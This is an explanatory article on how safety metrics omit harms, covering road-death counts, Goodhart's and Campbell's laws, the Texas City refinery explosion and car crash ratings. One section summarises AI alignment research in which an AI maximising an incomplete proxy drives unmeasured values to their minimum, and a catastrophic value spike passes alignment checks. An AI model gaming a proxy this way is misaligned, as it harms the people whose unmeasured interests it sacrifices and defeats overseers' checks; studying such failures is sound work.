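# Unmeasured costs and the limits of counting metrics in safety evaluation

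## What a safety count records and what it leaves out

Safety evaluation means judging how much harm a product, technology or policy causes and prevents. Evaluators mostly do this by counting. Road agencies count deaths and injuries, and companies that run driverless taxis count crashes per million miles. A counting metric is a tally of defined events, either alone or divided by an amount of activity. People always care about more kinds of harm than the metric counts, so it serves as a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the thing of interest. A decision based on a metric has an unmeasured cost when it causes or worsens a harm that the metric does not record.

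### The five parts of a count

Before anyone can calculate crashes per million miles, someone has to decide what counts as a crash, whose harm counts, how crashes are recorded, how much weight each crash gets, and how much driving to divide by. Each of these decisions can leave out some harm.

What a safety count records depends first on how it defines an event. In *How Do We Measure Harm in Transport?*, Koorey, Sim and Dioni repeat a question from the road-safety researcher Ezra Hauer about whether it is an accident if a bus brakes suddenly and a passenger is hurt, or if a closing car door takes off someone's finger. A definition that requires a collision excludes the bus passenger's broken wrist, no matter how many such injuries occur. Organizations differ even on which deaths to count. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, includes deaths up to a year after the crash and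 those in "non-traffic" incidents, such as a child run over in a driveway. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that regulates vehicle safety, applies different criteria.

A safety count can also leave out some of the people harmed. If a carmaker counts only deaths among the occupants of its cars, the figure will not change if a new model kills twice as many pedestrians. Harm to people other than a system's user or buyer is called external harm. An occupant-only metric has a blind spot for external harm, meaning that the evaluation does not measure it, however bad it becomes.

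A crash that fits the definition is counted only if it is reported, usually to the police. If a driver dents a parked car and settles in cash, the crash goes unrecorded. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) correct for this in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, a NHTSA report on the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. They treat police records of deaths as complete, but multiply the recorded number of vehicles in damage-only crashes by about 2.5.

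A plain crash count gives every crash a weight of one, so the weights are easy to overlook. Suppose two fleets each drive ten million miles. Fleet A has 20 crashes, each of which damages one vehicle and hurts nobody. Fleet B has 15 crashes, of which 14 are just as minor and one kills a pedestrian. Fleet B has the lower crash rate, 1.5 per million miles against 2.0. Simons and colleagues value a death at $11.26 million and a damaged vehicle in a damage-only crash at $5,251. With those weights, Fleet A's crashes caused about $105,000 of harm and Fleet B's caused more than $11.3 million.

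The last factor is exposure, the amount of activity in which harm could occur. An operator can lower its crash rate by adding easy motorway miles without making any city street safer. A steady rate can also hide growing harm, because if people drive twice as far at the same crash rate, the number of crashes doubles. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) reports that US road deaths fell by 4.3 percent from 2023 to 2024, while deaths per 100 million miles fell by 5.6 percent. The rate fell more than the number of deaths because Americans drove a little over 1 percent further.

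The parts fit into one expression:

M = (w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …) / E

Here each n is the recorded number of events of one kind that happened to qualifying people, each w is the weight of that kind of event, and E is exposure. If a harm has no n of its own, or its w is zero, it can grow indefinitely without changing M.

### Why some harms stay uncounted

Some harms are missing from a safety count only because nobody has added them up. Hospitals treat and record people who trip on broken pavement, but Koorey and colleagues point out that New Zealand's police crash system leaves them out because no vehicle was involved. An evaluator who wanted to include them in a measure of transport harm could start from hospital records, although these tend to describe the injury better than the place or the obstacle.

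Other harms can be counted, but only after extensive research. Kahane's *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* estimated how many deaths safety equipment prevented between 1960 and 2012, but gave no figure for nonfatal injuries because NHTSA did not yet have complete enough evaluations to support one. Simons and colleagues later had estimates by severity, which put the number of prevented injuries in the tens of millions. The equipment had been preventing these injuries before the research existed to count them.

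Some harms are even harder to express as a number, such as pain and severance. Koorey and colleagues list severance, in which people lose access to the facilities of their own community, among the less visible harms of reliance on motor vehicles. Analysts put a price on some of these harms by studying what people will pay to reduce a risk and inferring the value of lost quality of life. NHTSA's *Traffic Crashes Cost America $340 Billion in 2019* raises its total from $340 billion to nearly $1.4 trillion when it adds quality of life, so about three quarters of the larger sum comes from the part that is hardest to measure. Simons and colleagues concede that this part is subject to "a wide range of estimates and uncertainty". But leaving a harm out of the sum values it at zero, which hardly anyone would defend.

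The boundaries between these groups move as data and methods improve. The distinction still matters, because better record-keeping will add the missing pavement falls to the count but will do very little to capture severance.

### The case for counting

Counting is still useful despite these limits. An outsider who has the definition and the records can redo a count, and if the results differ, the two sides can find the step where they diverged. Nobody can do that with a company's assurance that it takes safety seriously. A stable definition also allows comparison over time. NHTSA recorded 41,025 road deaths in 2023 and 39,254 in 2024, and Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) gives the agency's estimate for 2025 as 36,640. People can use figures like these to hold a minister or a manufacturer to a promised reduction.

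Counting also reveals differences that no individual driver could notice. The death rate fell from 1.26 per 100 million miles in 2023 to 1.19 in 2024. Over the roughly 3.3 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2024, that difference amounts to about 2,300 lives.

The best evidence for the value of counting is what NHTSA has learned from it about vehicle safety standards. Simons and colleagues estimate that safety technologies in cars and light trucks saved more than 860,000 lives in the United States from 1968 to 2019. NHTSA's press release on the research, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, adds that the technologies prevented 49 million nonfatal injuries and damage to 65 million vehicles, and credits the agency's standards with all of these benefits. The report gives a more careful breakdown, attributing 552,174 of the lives saved, or 64 percent,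 to the standards and the rest to equipment that manufacturers adopted voluntarily. For 2019 alone, the estimate is 40,099 lives saved, 69 percent of them attributable to the standards.

Nobody can count a death that did not happen, so these figures come from a statistical model built on counts, which Kahane explains in his paper on 1960 to 2012. NHTSA's analysts first estimate how effective each technology is by comparing the crash records of vehicles built just before and just after a vehicle model received it. They then take the deaths that did occur and work backwards, removing one technology at a time. The later report seems to have changed little, since it gives 27,877 lives saved for 2012 and Kahane's paper gives 27,621.

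Kahane's example begins with 381 drivers who died in frontal collisions with other vehicles. All of them wore seat belts and drove cars with air bags and energy-absorbing steering columns.

| Technology removed | Estimated cut in deaths | Deaths without it | Lives it saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (actual deaths) | – | 381 | – |
| Frontal air bags | 25.3% | 510 | 129 |
| Three-point seat belts | 42% | 879 | 369 |
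| Energy-absorbing steering columns | 12.1% | 1,000 | 121 |

The 381 recorded deaths imply that the equipment prevented another 619. Removing the technologies in a different order would change how many of those prevented deaths are credited to each one, but not the total.

Simons and colleagues compared the benefits with what buyers paid for the equipment and for the extra fuel needed to carry its weight. The costs came to just over $1 trillion in 2019 dollars and the benefits to $17.3 trillion. A reader who distrusts putting a dollar value on lost quality of life can leave it out, and the benefits are still $3.7 trillion, about three and a half times the costs.

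The number of lives saved is less certain than the fact that lives were saved, because it depends on what the analyst assumes would have happened without the measures. Christopher Jensen, writing for the news organisation FairWarning, reported an estimate by the injury epidemiologist Leon Robertson of 5.8 million deaths averted between 1968 and 2015, nearly seven times NHTSA's figure. Robertson's estimate covered more, including state policies and the enforcement of drink-driving laws, but the gap is still a reminder that figures for lives saved come from models.

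Kahane's estimate also has limits. Of the 613,501 lives it counts as saved from 1960 to 2012, 610,566 were those of people inside cars and light trucks. His model leaves out the effects of buyers moving between cars and light trucks, so it measures the effect of the equipment rather than of everything that changed about vehicles. The count was still very useful. Seat belts account for 15,485 of the lives saved in 2012, more than half of that year's total, and an evaluator did not need a complete account of road harm to see that people should wear them.

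### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and the McNamara fallacy

Problems are more likely once people use a count to guide decisions. Three well-known warnings about this describe different failures, though writers often treat them as interchangeable.

Goodhart's law comes from monetary economics. In *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975, reprinted 1984), Charles Goodhart discussed the new practice of setting targets for the money supply. Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* traces the paper to a conference that the Reserve Bank of Australia called in 1975. Goodhart argued that a regularity observed in data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose that fleets with fewer crashes have also had fewer deaths. A manager who is told to cut crashes focuses on parking scrapes, because they are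 common and easy to prevent. The crash rate falls but deaths do not, which breaks the old link between the two. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, use the name more broadly, for several distinct ways in which pushing further on a metric becomes useless or harmful.

Campbell's law comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more heavily officials rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it become, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" under observation. The indicator becomes less accurate, as when police forces under political pressure record serious crimes as lesser ones. The activity being measured also gets worse. Campbell's grimmest example was the Vietnam War, where the US Army reported its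 progress in enemy dead and having bodies to count became a military aim in itself. In a vehicle fleet, drivers whose bonus depends on a clean record might keep quiet about a collision, which would make the count inaccurate. Their conduct would also get worse if they drove away from people they had hurt.

The two laws overlap somewhat. Goodhart later remarked that authorities who set a target also have an incentive to show that they met it, and may overlook manipulation by the people they regulate, which is close to Campbell's point.

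The McNamara fallacy is named after Robert McNamara, a former president of Ford who was US defence secretary for much of the Vietnam War and relied heavily on statistics to manage it. The pollster Daniel Yankelovich described the fallacy in four steps in a 1971 article, "Interpreting the New Life Styles". People first measure what is easy to measure, which Yankelovich thought was fine as far as it goes. They then disregard everything else or give it an arbitrary value, presume that it is unimportant, and finally deny that it exists. Honest managers of a vehicle fleet can commit the fallacy even with a complete, accurate crash record and no targets or bonuses tied to it. They do so if they conclude from a low crash rate that pedestrians who have stopped crossing the road have no grounds for complaint. Auditing the crash record would not correct this mistake, because it lies in what the managers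 concluded from the record.

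## Why steering by a partial measure can make things worse

A manager with an accurate crash record can still do harm by trying hard to reduce the number of recorded crashes. Time, money and engineering effort are limited, so once the easy improvements are gone, reducing recorded crashes further has to make something else worse. If the record leaves out that other effect, the manager sees only the improvement. Computer scientists and economists have worked out when such a trade-off does damage and how large the damage can be.

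### A model of an incomplete goal

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) models a person who gives a powerful machine an incomplete description of what she wants. The mathematics does not require a machine. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth points out that the same model fits people who care about education and measure test scores.

The model represents the world as a list of L numerical attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L). For a road agency, these might be occupant safety, pedestrian safety and how easily people can cross the street. The person wants more of each attribute, so the true value of a state of the world, U(s), rises with every one. Resources are limited by a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. Once C(s) reaches 0, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute k cannot fall below a floor, mₖ.

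The person gives the machine a proxy, Ũ, that depends on only J of the L attributes. The machine then changes the world step by step until the proxy is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about which steps it takes.

Their Theorem 1 concerns where this process ends. If it settles at a state s*, then

s*ₖ = mₖ for every unmeasured attribute k.

Maximising the proxy pushes every unmeasured attribute to its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a measured attribute. This would increase the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum. A road agency that maximised only occupant safety would therefore end up with pedestrian safety as low as physically possible.

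Theorem 1 does not establish that the person is worse off, because she might care very little about the attributes that fell. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which she must eventually lose. It states that these two claims are equivalent:

1. For every number u, the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact.
2. For every u, every proxy that omits some attribute and every omitted attribute k, there is a number B such that if mₖ < B, pursuing the proxy eventually brings U down to u or lower.

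A compact set is one that is closed and bounded. Here, compactness means roughly that if the world changes far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worth less than u.

The proof that the first claim implies the second starts with the set of states worth at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. If attribute k's floor is low enough, the machine can give up some of k from that state to raise a measured attribute, and so reach a higher proxy score than any state in the set. A machine that pushes the proxy above the set's highest score and keeps it there must therefore be in a state worth less than u. For the other direction, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suppose that the set is not compact. The world can then change without limit in some direction and still be worth at least u, and they construct a proxy that the machine can maximise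 by moving in that direction.

The theorem requires that U, Ũ and C be continuous and rise with every attribute they depend on, that the machine maximize the proxy fully, and that the floor be low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a set of assumptions that guarantees compactness. The main one is diminishing returns, meaning that the extra value from each unit of resources spent on an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. The others are that the attributes contribute separately to value and to cost, and that the cost of raising an attribute further never approaches zero.

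### An example with two attributes

Suppose that a is occupant safety and b is pedestrian safety, in invented units, and that an agency measures only a:

Value = a + b, with a² + b² ≤ 100, a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0

Because the constraint uses squares, each further unit of safety takes more resources than the one before. The table shows the agency's path from two starting points. In both cases, the agency leaves b unchanged until it runs out of spare resources, then raises a along the limit by reducing b.

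| Stage | First start (a, b) | Value | Second start (a, b) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (6, 6) | 12 | (3, 3) | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | (8, 6) | 14 | (9.54, 3) | 12.54 |
| Further along the limit | (9.74, 2.26) | 12 | (9.74, 2.26) | 12 |
| a at its maximum | (10, 0) | 10 | (10, 0) | 10 |

Raising a from 6 to 8 while b stays at 6 increases the value from 12 to 14, very close to the maximum of 14.14, which requires a and b to be equal at about 7.07. After that, the agency can raise a only by reducing b, and each further increase in a requires a larger reduction in b. At (8, 6), a small reduction in b allows an increase in a three quarters as large. By the time a reaches 9.74, the increase is less than a quarter as large. Beyond that point the value is below 12, so the agency has made things worse than when it started, even though its measure has improved at every step.

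If the agency starts at (3, 3), steering by the partial measure takes it to the same lopsided state but still leaves it better off, because it started with so little. It ends 4.14 short of the best possible value.

A partial measure is most likely to help when there are spare resources, because improving what it measures then doesn't require taking resources from anything else. It can also help when the unmeasured attribute is already so low that little is left to lose. It is most dangerous when both the measured and unmeasured attributes are fairly good and the people in charge keep trying to raise the measured one.

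The early gain is not guaranteed either. The agency in the table left pedestrian safety alone while it had spare resources, but reducing it would not have lowered the agency's measure. If the agency had let b fall from 6 to 0 while raising a from 6 to 6.1, its measure would have risen while the value dropped from 12 to 6.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, because of this possibility, the only safe instruction for a machine that may behave in the worst possible way is to switch off immediately. They get better results by assuming that the machine wastes nothing, or by forbidding it to change the unmeasured attributes. An agency that had to keep b at 6 would stop at a = 8, and all of its measured gain would be real, but it would need some way of knowing whether b had changed.

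Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes cannot sum to more than 100. When the designers optimise only for revenue and engagement quality, the total value rises, levels off and then falls quickly. The same happens with any other pair, so measuring a different pair would not have prevented the fall.

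### How much the theorem proves

Neth argues that Theorem 2 is easy to overread. It shows that pursuing a partial measure would be harmful if the floors were low enough, but in a particular case they may not be. His example keeps value as a + b but uses the constraint 2ᵃ + 2ᵇ ≤ 20, with neither attribute below zero. Maximising a leads to a value of about 4.25, which is a loss from (3, 3), where the value is 6, and a small gain from (2, 2), where it is 4. The gain occurs only because b cannot fall below zero. If b could fall to −10, a would still never exceed about 4.32, and the value would end near −5.7.

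Neth's other objection is that the compactness condition excludes too many cases. It cannot hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get, yet partial measures can still do harm in a world with such a limit. He proposes two conditions in its place. Under Minimal Balance, no best possible state has every unmeasured attribute at its minimum. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that maximising the measure will miss the best outcome. Under Actual Balance, some unmeasured attribute is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximising the measure will then make things worse than they are today.

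The two-attribute example meets Minimal Balance from either starting point, since the best state has b at 7.07. It meets Actual Balance only from (6, 6), because the best state with b at zero is worth 10, which is less than the 12 that (6, 6) is worth but more than the 6 that the other starting point is worth. Actual Balance is therefore a useful test for evaluators, who can ask whether anyone would accept the best achievable score if the unmeasured harm became as bad as possible. If nobody would, pushing the measure far enough will do net harm. As Neth acknowledges, these results concern the long run and don't show how soon the loss begins.

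### Paying for the measured task

Safety measures usually steer people, who, unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's machine, have preferences of their own and will often do some good work that nobody measures. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer pays such people for only part of their job. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects this economic literature to the problem of specifying goals for AI.

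Their leading example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. The teacher divides effort between basic skills, t₁, which the tests measure, and higher-order thinking, t₂, which they do not. The employer observes a score equal to t₁ plus random noise and pays a fixed sum plus α times the score. The teacher's cost of effort is C(t₁, t₂). The effect of raising α depends on C₁₂, which measures how effort on one task changes the cost of adding a little more effort on the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks compete, and a higher α draws effort away from higher-order thinking. If it is negative, the tasks complement each other, and paying for test scores increases effort on both.

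When the teacher puts some effort into each task, the best bonus rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task, r is the teacher's aversion to risk, and σ² is the amount of noise in the score. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task becomes more burdensome as the teacher does more of it. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the unmeasured effort lost for each extra unit of measured effort, so the numerator is the gain on the measured task minus the loss on the other. The denominator lowers the bonus to account for the risk that noise imposes on the teacher.

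Suppose that the score contains no noise, so the denominator is 1, and that B₁ is 4 and B₂ is 3. If the tasks do not affect each other, the best bonus rate is 4. The best rate falls to 2.5 if each unit of measured effort displaces half a unit of unmeasured effort, and rises to 5.5 if it adds half a unit. If measured effort displaces unmeasured effort at the same rate but B₂ is 10, the best bonus rate is −1, which means the employer should penalise high scores rather than reward them.

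The same distinction applies to safety work. A crew that repairs leaking pipes may prevent both falls on wet floors and large fires, so a bonus for fewer falls might reduce fires too. But if supervisors must choose between an hour of ladder training and an hour of testing relief valves, the bonus encourages them to choose the ladder training.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's strongest result applies when every hour spent on one task is an hour lost to another. In their example, a homeowner can measure a builder's punctuality but not his care and attention to detail. If the job is worthless without care, any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to neglect care altogether. The best contract is then a fixed wage, even if the builder does not mind risk. This assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks.

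The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure, and restaurant chains gave their own managers far weaker incentives than they gave their franchisees. Other explanations are possible. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention one for home building, where owners often change the design, so a deadline clause would lose its force.

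They also found that the employer can reduce the conflict by putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, and offering strong bonuses only in the first. On that reasoning, a plant could reward one group of staff for preventing falls and pay a separate group a fixed salary to prevent explosions.

### When nothing is left out

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that even measuring everything is not always enough. The paper considers researchers who train an AI system, check that its values are close to human values, and then let it optimise the world with ever greater power. It examines how close the match must be to rule out a catastrophe, defined as human value being driven to the lowest level possible in the paper's model.

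Their simplest case has a finite number of states and a limit on how often human and AI values may differ. They illustrate it with a railway junction where two switches have four possible settings. Humans value these at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last setting makes two trains collide. An AI system that agreed exactly about the first three settings but valued the collision at 1 would be right about three quarters of the settings and still choose the crash. If humans consider no state perfect, the researchers can rule out such a system only by requiring agreement about every state. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, so even one disagreement in a million could be fatal. The requirement is looser if humans consider several states perfect, because to choose a bad state the system would have to be wrong about all of those as well.

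In a second version, the world varies continuously and small differences in value are acceptable. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic set of values can pass any such test, however strict. They construct one by copying human values almost everywhere and adding a spike at the worst possible state. The spike is so narrow that random checks will almost never land on it, but a sufficiently powerful optimiser will find it.

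The measure matches the true value in most states, but not all. If it were within some amount ε of the true value in every possible state, maximising it would give a result at most 2ε below the best achievable true value. Safety data rarely establish such a bound, because they come from ordinary operation and describe conditions that people have already experienced. Optimising hard for a measure can move a system into conditions that the data do not cover.

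The third version is closest to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. The system's objective now includes every attribute that people care about and differs from theirs only in how it trades them off. In some states, no attribute can rise without another falling. Cross and colleagues show that if any such state is worth η or less to people, some proxy that includes every attribute will bring human value down to η or less. In the two-attribute example, a measure of 10a + b includes pedestrian safety but gives it a tenth of the weight of occupant safety. Maximising it leads to roughly (9.95, 1), which is worth about 10.9, so an agency that started at (6, 6) again loses value. Pursuing a safety count can therefore worsen a harm that the count includes, if the harm's weight is too low.

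These results depend on strong assumptions. The possible values, or in the third version the attributes, must be bounded, and the damage appears as optimising power becomes unlimited, which no safety agency's is. The theorems also show only that bad proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say that the spiked example is not very natural, and that they cannot estimate how likely such a proxy is without further assumptions about how training produces it.

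### The Texas City refinery explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a unit that processes hydrocarbons. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion*, a distillation tower flooded and came under too much pressure, and flammable material shot out of a vent stack. The explosions that followed killed 15 workers and injured 180. The Board found that all 15 died in or near work trailers, some parked as close as 121 feet from the drum that released the liquid and vapour.

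Safety engineers distinguish personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls and cuts, from process safety, which concerns keeping dangerous materials contained. An injury rate mostly reflects personal safety, because falls and cuts are far more common than explosions. Parking a trailer beside a vent stack, for example, doesn't raise the rate until an explosion injures someone.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's final report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), lists process safety metrics among its four key issues. The Board concluded that BP had relied on the refinery's low personal injury rate as a sign of safety, and that this had given a false picture of process safety. It also found that the refinery's safety goals and rewards concentrated on personal safety. A separate panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined BP's five American refineries and also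 found that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence that process safety was acceptable. The Board reported that one of the panel's ten recommendations was for BP's corporate board to monitor safety performance closely.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, also used injury rates to guide its work, focusing inspections on sites where those rates were high. The Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reports that the Board's lead investigator called this focus important but said it had reduced attention to rarer, catastrophic accidents. OSHA had carried out only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005. It also made unplanned visits after accidents and complaints, but the Board found that these were typically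 shorter and narrower, CBS News reported.

OSHA's choice closely resembles the two-attribute example. Inspectors have limited time, so the days they spend at sites with many minor injuries leave fewer for a refinery with few injuries and dangerous equipment. A low injury rate therefore made an inspection of the refinery less likely, whatever the state of its equipment.

It is harder to show that steering by injury rates caused the explosion. The Board also blamed cost-cutting, pressure to keep up production and a failure to invest, and PBS NewsHour headlined its story *Cost-Cutting Led to BP Refinery Fire, Report Concludes*. A company trying to save money might have neglected its equipment even if it had never calculated an injury rate. OSHA had too few inspectors qualified to enforce the process safety rules, so it might not have sent one to Texas City even if its priorities had been different.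 An inspection also might not have led BP to move the trailers or replace the vent stack. The Baker panel cannot settle the matter, because its task did not include finding the root causes of the explosion.

The record best supports the claim that a low injury rate gave false reassurance. People who believed the refinery was safe had less reason to question cuts to maintenance. There is less evidence that rewards for fewer injuries drew effort away from process safety, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict. To show that, investigators would need to compare maintenance spending or staff time before and after BP introduced those rewards, or compare Texas City with a refinery that had a similar budget but different rewards. Cost is also easy to measure, and managers were under pressure to reduce it, so the theory may explain more about the effect of cost targets at Texas City than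 about the effect of injury targets.

### How much an injury rate can reveal

American employers commonly report a recordable injury rate, which is the number of work injuries that need more than first aid per 200,000 hours worked, or roughly a year's work by 100 full-time employees. Besides not reflecting the risk of explosions, the rate varies widely by chance at small sites. A site with 500 workers, who together work a million hours a year, should expect five recordable injuries a year if its underlying rate is 1.0. If injuries happen independently, chance alone will put the yearly count between two and nine in about 93 percent of years, for a reported rate between 0.4 and 1.8.

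A manager who receives a bonus because the rate fell from 1.4 to 0.8 may therefore be rewarded for luck. Luck also distorts comparisons between sites. A second site of the same size that was truly half as dangerous would still record at least as many injuries as the first in nearly one year out of four. The incentive to hide injuries that Campbell's law predicts is also strong at a small site, where omitting two or three cases can greatly change the rate.

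The statistical objection is much weaker for large samples. A company or industry whose employees work 100 million hours a year at the same underlying rate should expect 500 recordable injuries. Its reported rate would usually be between about 0.91 and 1.09, so chance alone would almost certainly not explain a fall to 0.8. A regulator can reasonably use such figures to compare industries or check whether ordinary injuries are becoming less common. A small site can combine several years of data, although its equipment and staff may change in the meantime.

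An injury rate can miss the risk of explosions even when it is based on a larger sample. A refinery with a one in 100 chance of a major explosion each year has about a 90 percent chance of getting through a decade without one, and its injury rate could be excellent throughout. Among 100 such refineries, an explosion would happen about once a year on average, and a regulator who counted explosions separately would soon notice. But if the regulator had only their combined injury rate, measuring it more precisely would not show which refineries had trailers parked next to a vent stack.

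## Car ratings that scored only the people inside

A New Car Assessment Programme (NCAP) tests new cars and publishes safety ratings, usually as stars, to help buyers choose between them. NHTSA started its programme in 1978. Euro NCAP, which includes seven European governments as well as motoring and consumer organisations, started in 1997. A star rating predicts injuries from a few staged crashes instead of counting real ones, but like a count, it depends on choices about what to include. In the United States, the stars have only ever reflected the risk to people inside the tested car.

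### From a crash test to a star

*Vehicle Safety* (2005), a US Government Accountability Office review for Congress, describes the classic American method of rating cars. In the frontal test, contractors tow a car into a rigid barrier at 35 mph. In the side test, they tow a 3,015-pound trolley with a crushable face into the driver's side at 38.5 mph. The rollover rating depends mostly on the distance between the left and right wheels divided by twice the height of the vehicle's centre of gravity. The lower the result, the more easily the vehicle tips over. A swerving test on a track can change the rating by no more than half a star.

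The frontal rating depends on two dummies, belted into the front seats. Each is the size of an average man, about 5 feet 9 inches tall and 170 pounds. Sensors record the deceleration of the chest in g (multiples of gravity) and the movement of the head. From the head readings, engineers calculate the Head Injury Criterion (HIC), a number that rises with both the strength and the duration of the blow. NHTSA then converts each reading into a probability of serious injury, using curves based on data about human injuries. The classic curves were:

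P(head) = 1 / (1 + e^(5.02 − 0.00351 × HIC))

P(chest) = 1 / (1 + e^(5.55 − 0.0693 × chest g))

If the head and chest injuries are independent, the chance of at least one is P(head) + P(chest) − P(head) × P(chest). This chance determines the frontal stars, while the side stars depend only on the chance of chest injury.

| Stars | Chance of serious injury, frontal test | Chance of serious injury, side test |
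|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% or less | 5% or less |
| 4 | 11–20% | 6–10% |
| 3 | 21–35% | 11–20% |
| 2 | 36–45% | 21–25% |
| 1 | 46% or more | 26% or more |

In one test that GAO reproduces, a front-seat dummy had a HIC of 268 and a chest deceleration of 42 g. The curves give a 1.7 percent chance of serious head injury and a 6.7 percent chance of serious chest injury, or about 8 percent combined, which earns five stars. A HIC of 900 and a chest deceleration of 55 g would give 13 percent and 15 percent, or about 26 percent combined, which would earn three stars.

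The dummies also recorded forces on the neck, pelvis, legs and feet, but none of these affected the stars. In the side test, head readings did not count either. NHTSA published dangerously high head readings separately as a "safety concern", so a car could have both five stars for side protection and a warning about head injury.

NHTSA last made a major change to its crash tests for the 2011 model year, when it added a sideways collision with a pole. Its overall star rating still depends on frontal, side and rollover results. The agency chose 37 vehicles for testing in 2025, according to SlashGear's *Here's How Car Safety Ratings Are Determined By The NHTSA & IIHS*. Because it carries over ratings for models that have barely changed, its ratings cover 87 percent of new vehicles.

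### What five stars can and cannot tell a buyer

A rigid barrier does not move, so a car that hits one absorbs exactly its own energy of motion. The test is equivalent to a head-on crash between two identical cars. GAO therefore warns that frontal ratings are comparable only between vehicles of the same class whose weights are within 250 pounds of each other.

Suppose a 3,000-pound car and a 5,000-pound sport utility vehicle (SUV) collide head-on, each travelling at 35 mph, and stay locked together. By conservation of momentum, the wreck moves in the SUV's original direction at 8.75 mph. The SUV's speed changes by about 26 mph and the car's by about 44 mph, whereas in the barrier test each would change by about 35 mph. The car's driver faces a much more violent crash than the test used to rate the car, and the SUV's driver faces a milder one. In this collision, a five-star small car could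 protect its driver less well than a four-star SUV would. Side ratings do not have this problem because the same trolley hits every vehicle.

Star ratings also don't help buyers compare cars when nearly every car gets nearly the same rating. GAO found in 2005 that most vehicles were getting four or five stars. NHTSA then made the programme harder, but the ratings bunched together again. The consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA in August that nearly every new vehicle now earns four or five stars because the agency has not significantly updated the core tests in years.

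Bunching partly reflects cars' improvement in the tests, but it hides the differences that remain. Under the classic frontal scale, a car with a 2 percent chance of serious injury and a car with a 10 percent chance both got five stars. The maker of the second car could not improve its rating by reducing that risk. NHTSA can restore the incentive by making five stars harder to earn, as Consumer Reports recommends, but it will have to keep doing so.

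### Who was missing from the tests

The classic crash tests include no pedestrians or cyclists, and a concrete barrier cannot show how badly a driver in another car would be injured. The star ratings from these tests therefore do not measure harm to people outside the car. They also apply only to people wearing seat belts, since testers belt in every dummy.

The choice of dummy creates a less obvious gap, because a dummy modeled on an average-sized man poorly represents many of the people who ride in cars. Short drivers, for example, usually sit closer to the steering wheel. NHTSA now also uses dummies that represent a woman smaller than about 95 percent of women. But as Vogel (2026) points out, the agency puts them in the driver's seat only for the side pole test. The driver dummy in the frontal test still represents an average-sized man.

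The gap in fatality risk between women and men appears to have shrunk. NHTSA estimates that it was 18 percent overall, but 6.3 percent in vehicles from 2010 to 2020 and 2.9 percent in those from 2015 to 2020. Much of the equipment that carmakers developed using male dummies evidently protects women too, so leaving a group out of a test doesn't prove that its members are poorly protected. However, the figures cover only deaths, and an average for all women could hide a larger risk for the smallest women.

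The THOR-05F, a crash-test dummy that better represents small women, is close to use. The U.S. Department of Transportation says its shape and crash response are based on female bodies, and that it has sensors for injuries to the brain, chest, abdomen, pelvis and lower legs. The department will consider using it for ratings after publishing a final rule. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* reports that the dummy is expected to be used in new-car tests starting in 2027 or 2028. Carmakers can buy it and test their designs before then, but car buyers will not see the results in the star ratings until NHTSA adopts it.

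### How Europe put pedestrians into the stars

European testers assessed pedestrian protection much earlier. When GAO compared programmes in 2005, those in Europe, Australia and Japan all had pedestrian tests and the American one did not. Euro NCAP fired artificial heads and legs at the fronts of cars and at first awarded up to four stars for pedestrian protection, separate from the stars for adult occupants. A dangerously stiff bonnet did not lower the occupant rating, so a carmaker could advertise five occupant stars and leave out a poor pedestrian result, although anyone who looked up the car would find both.

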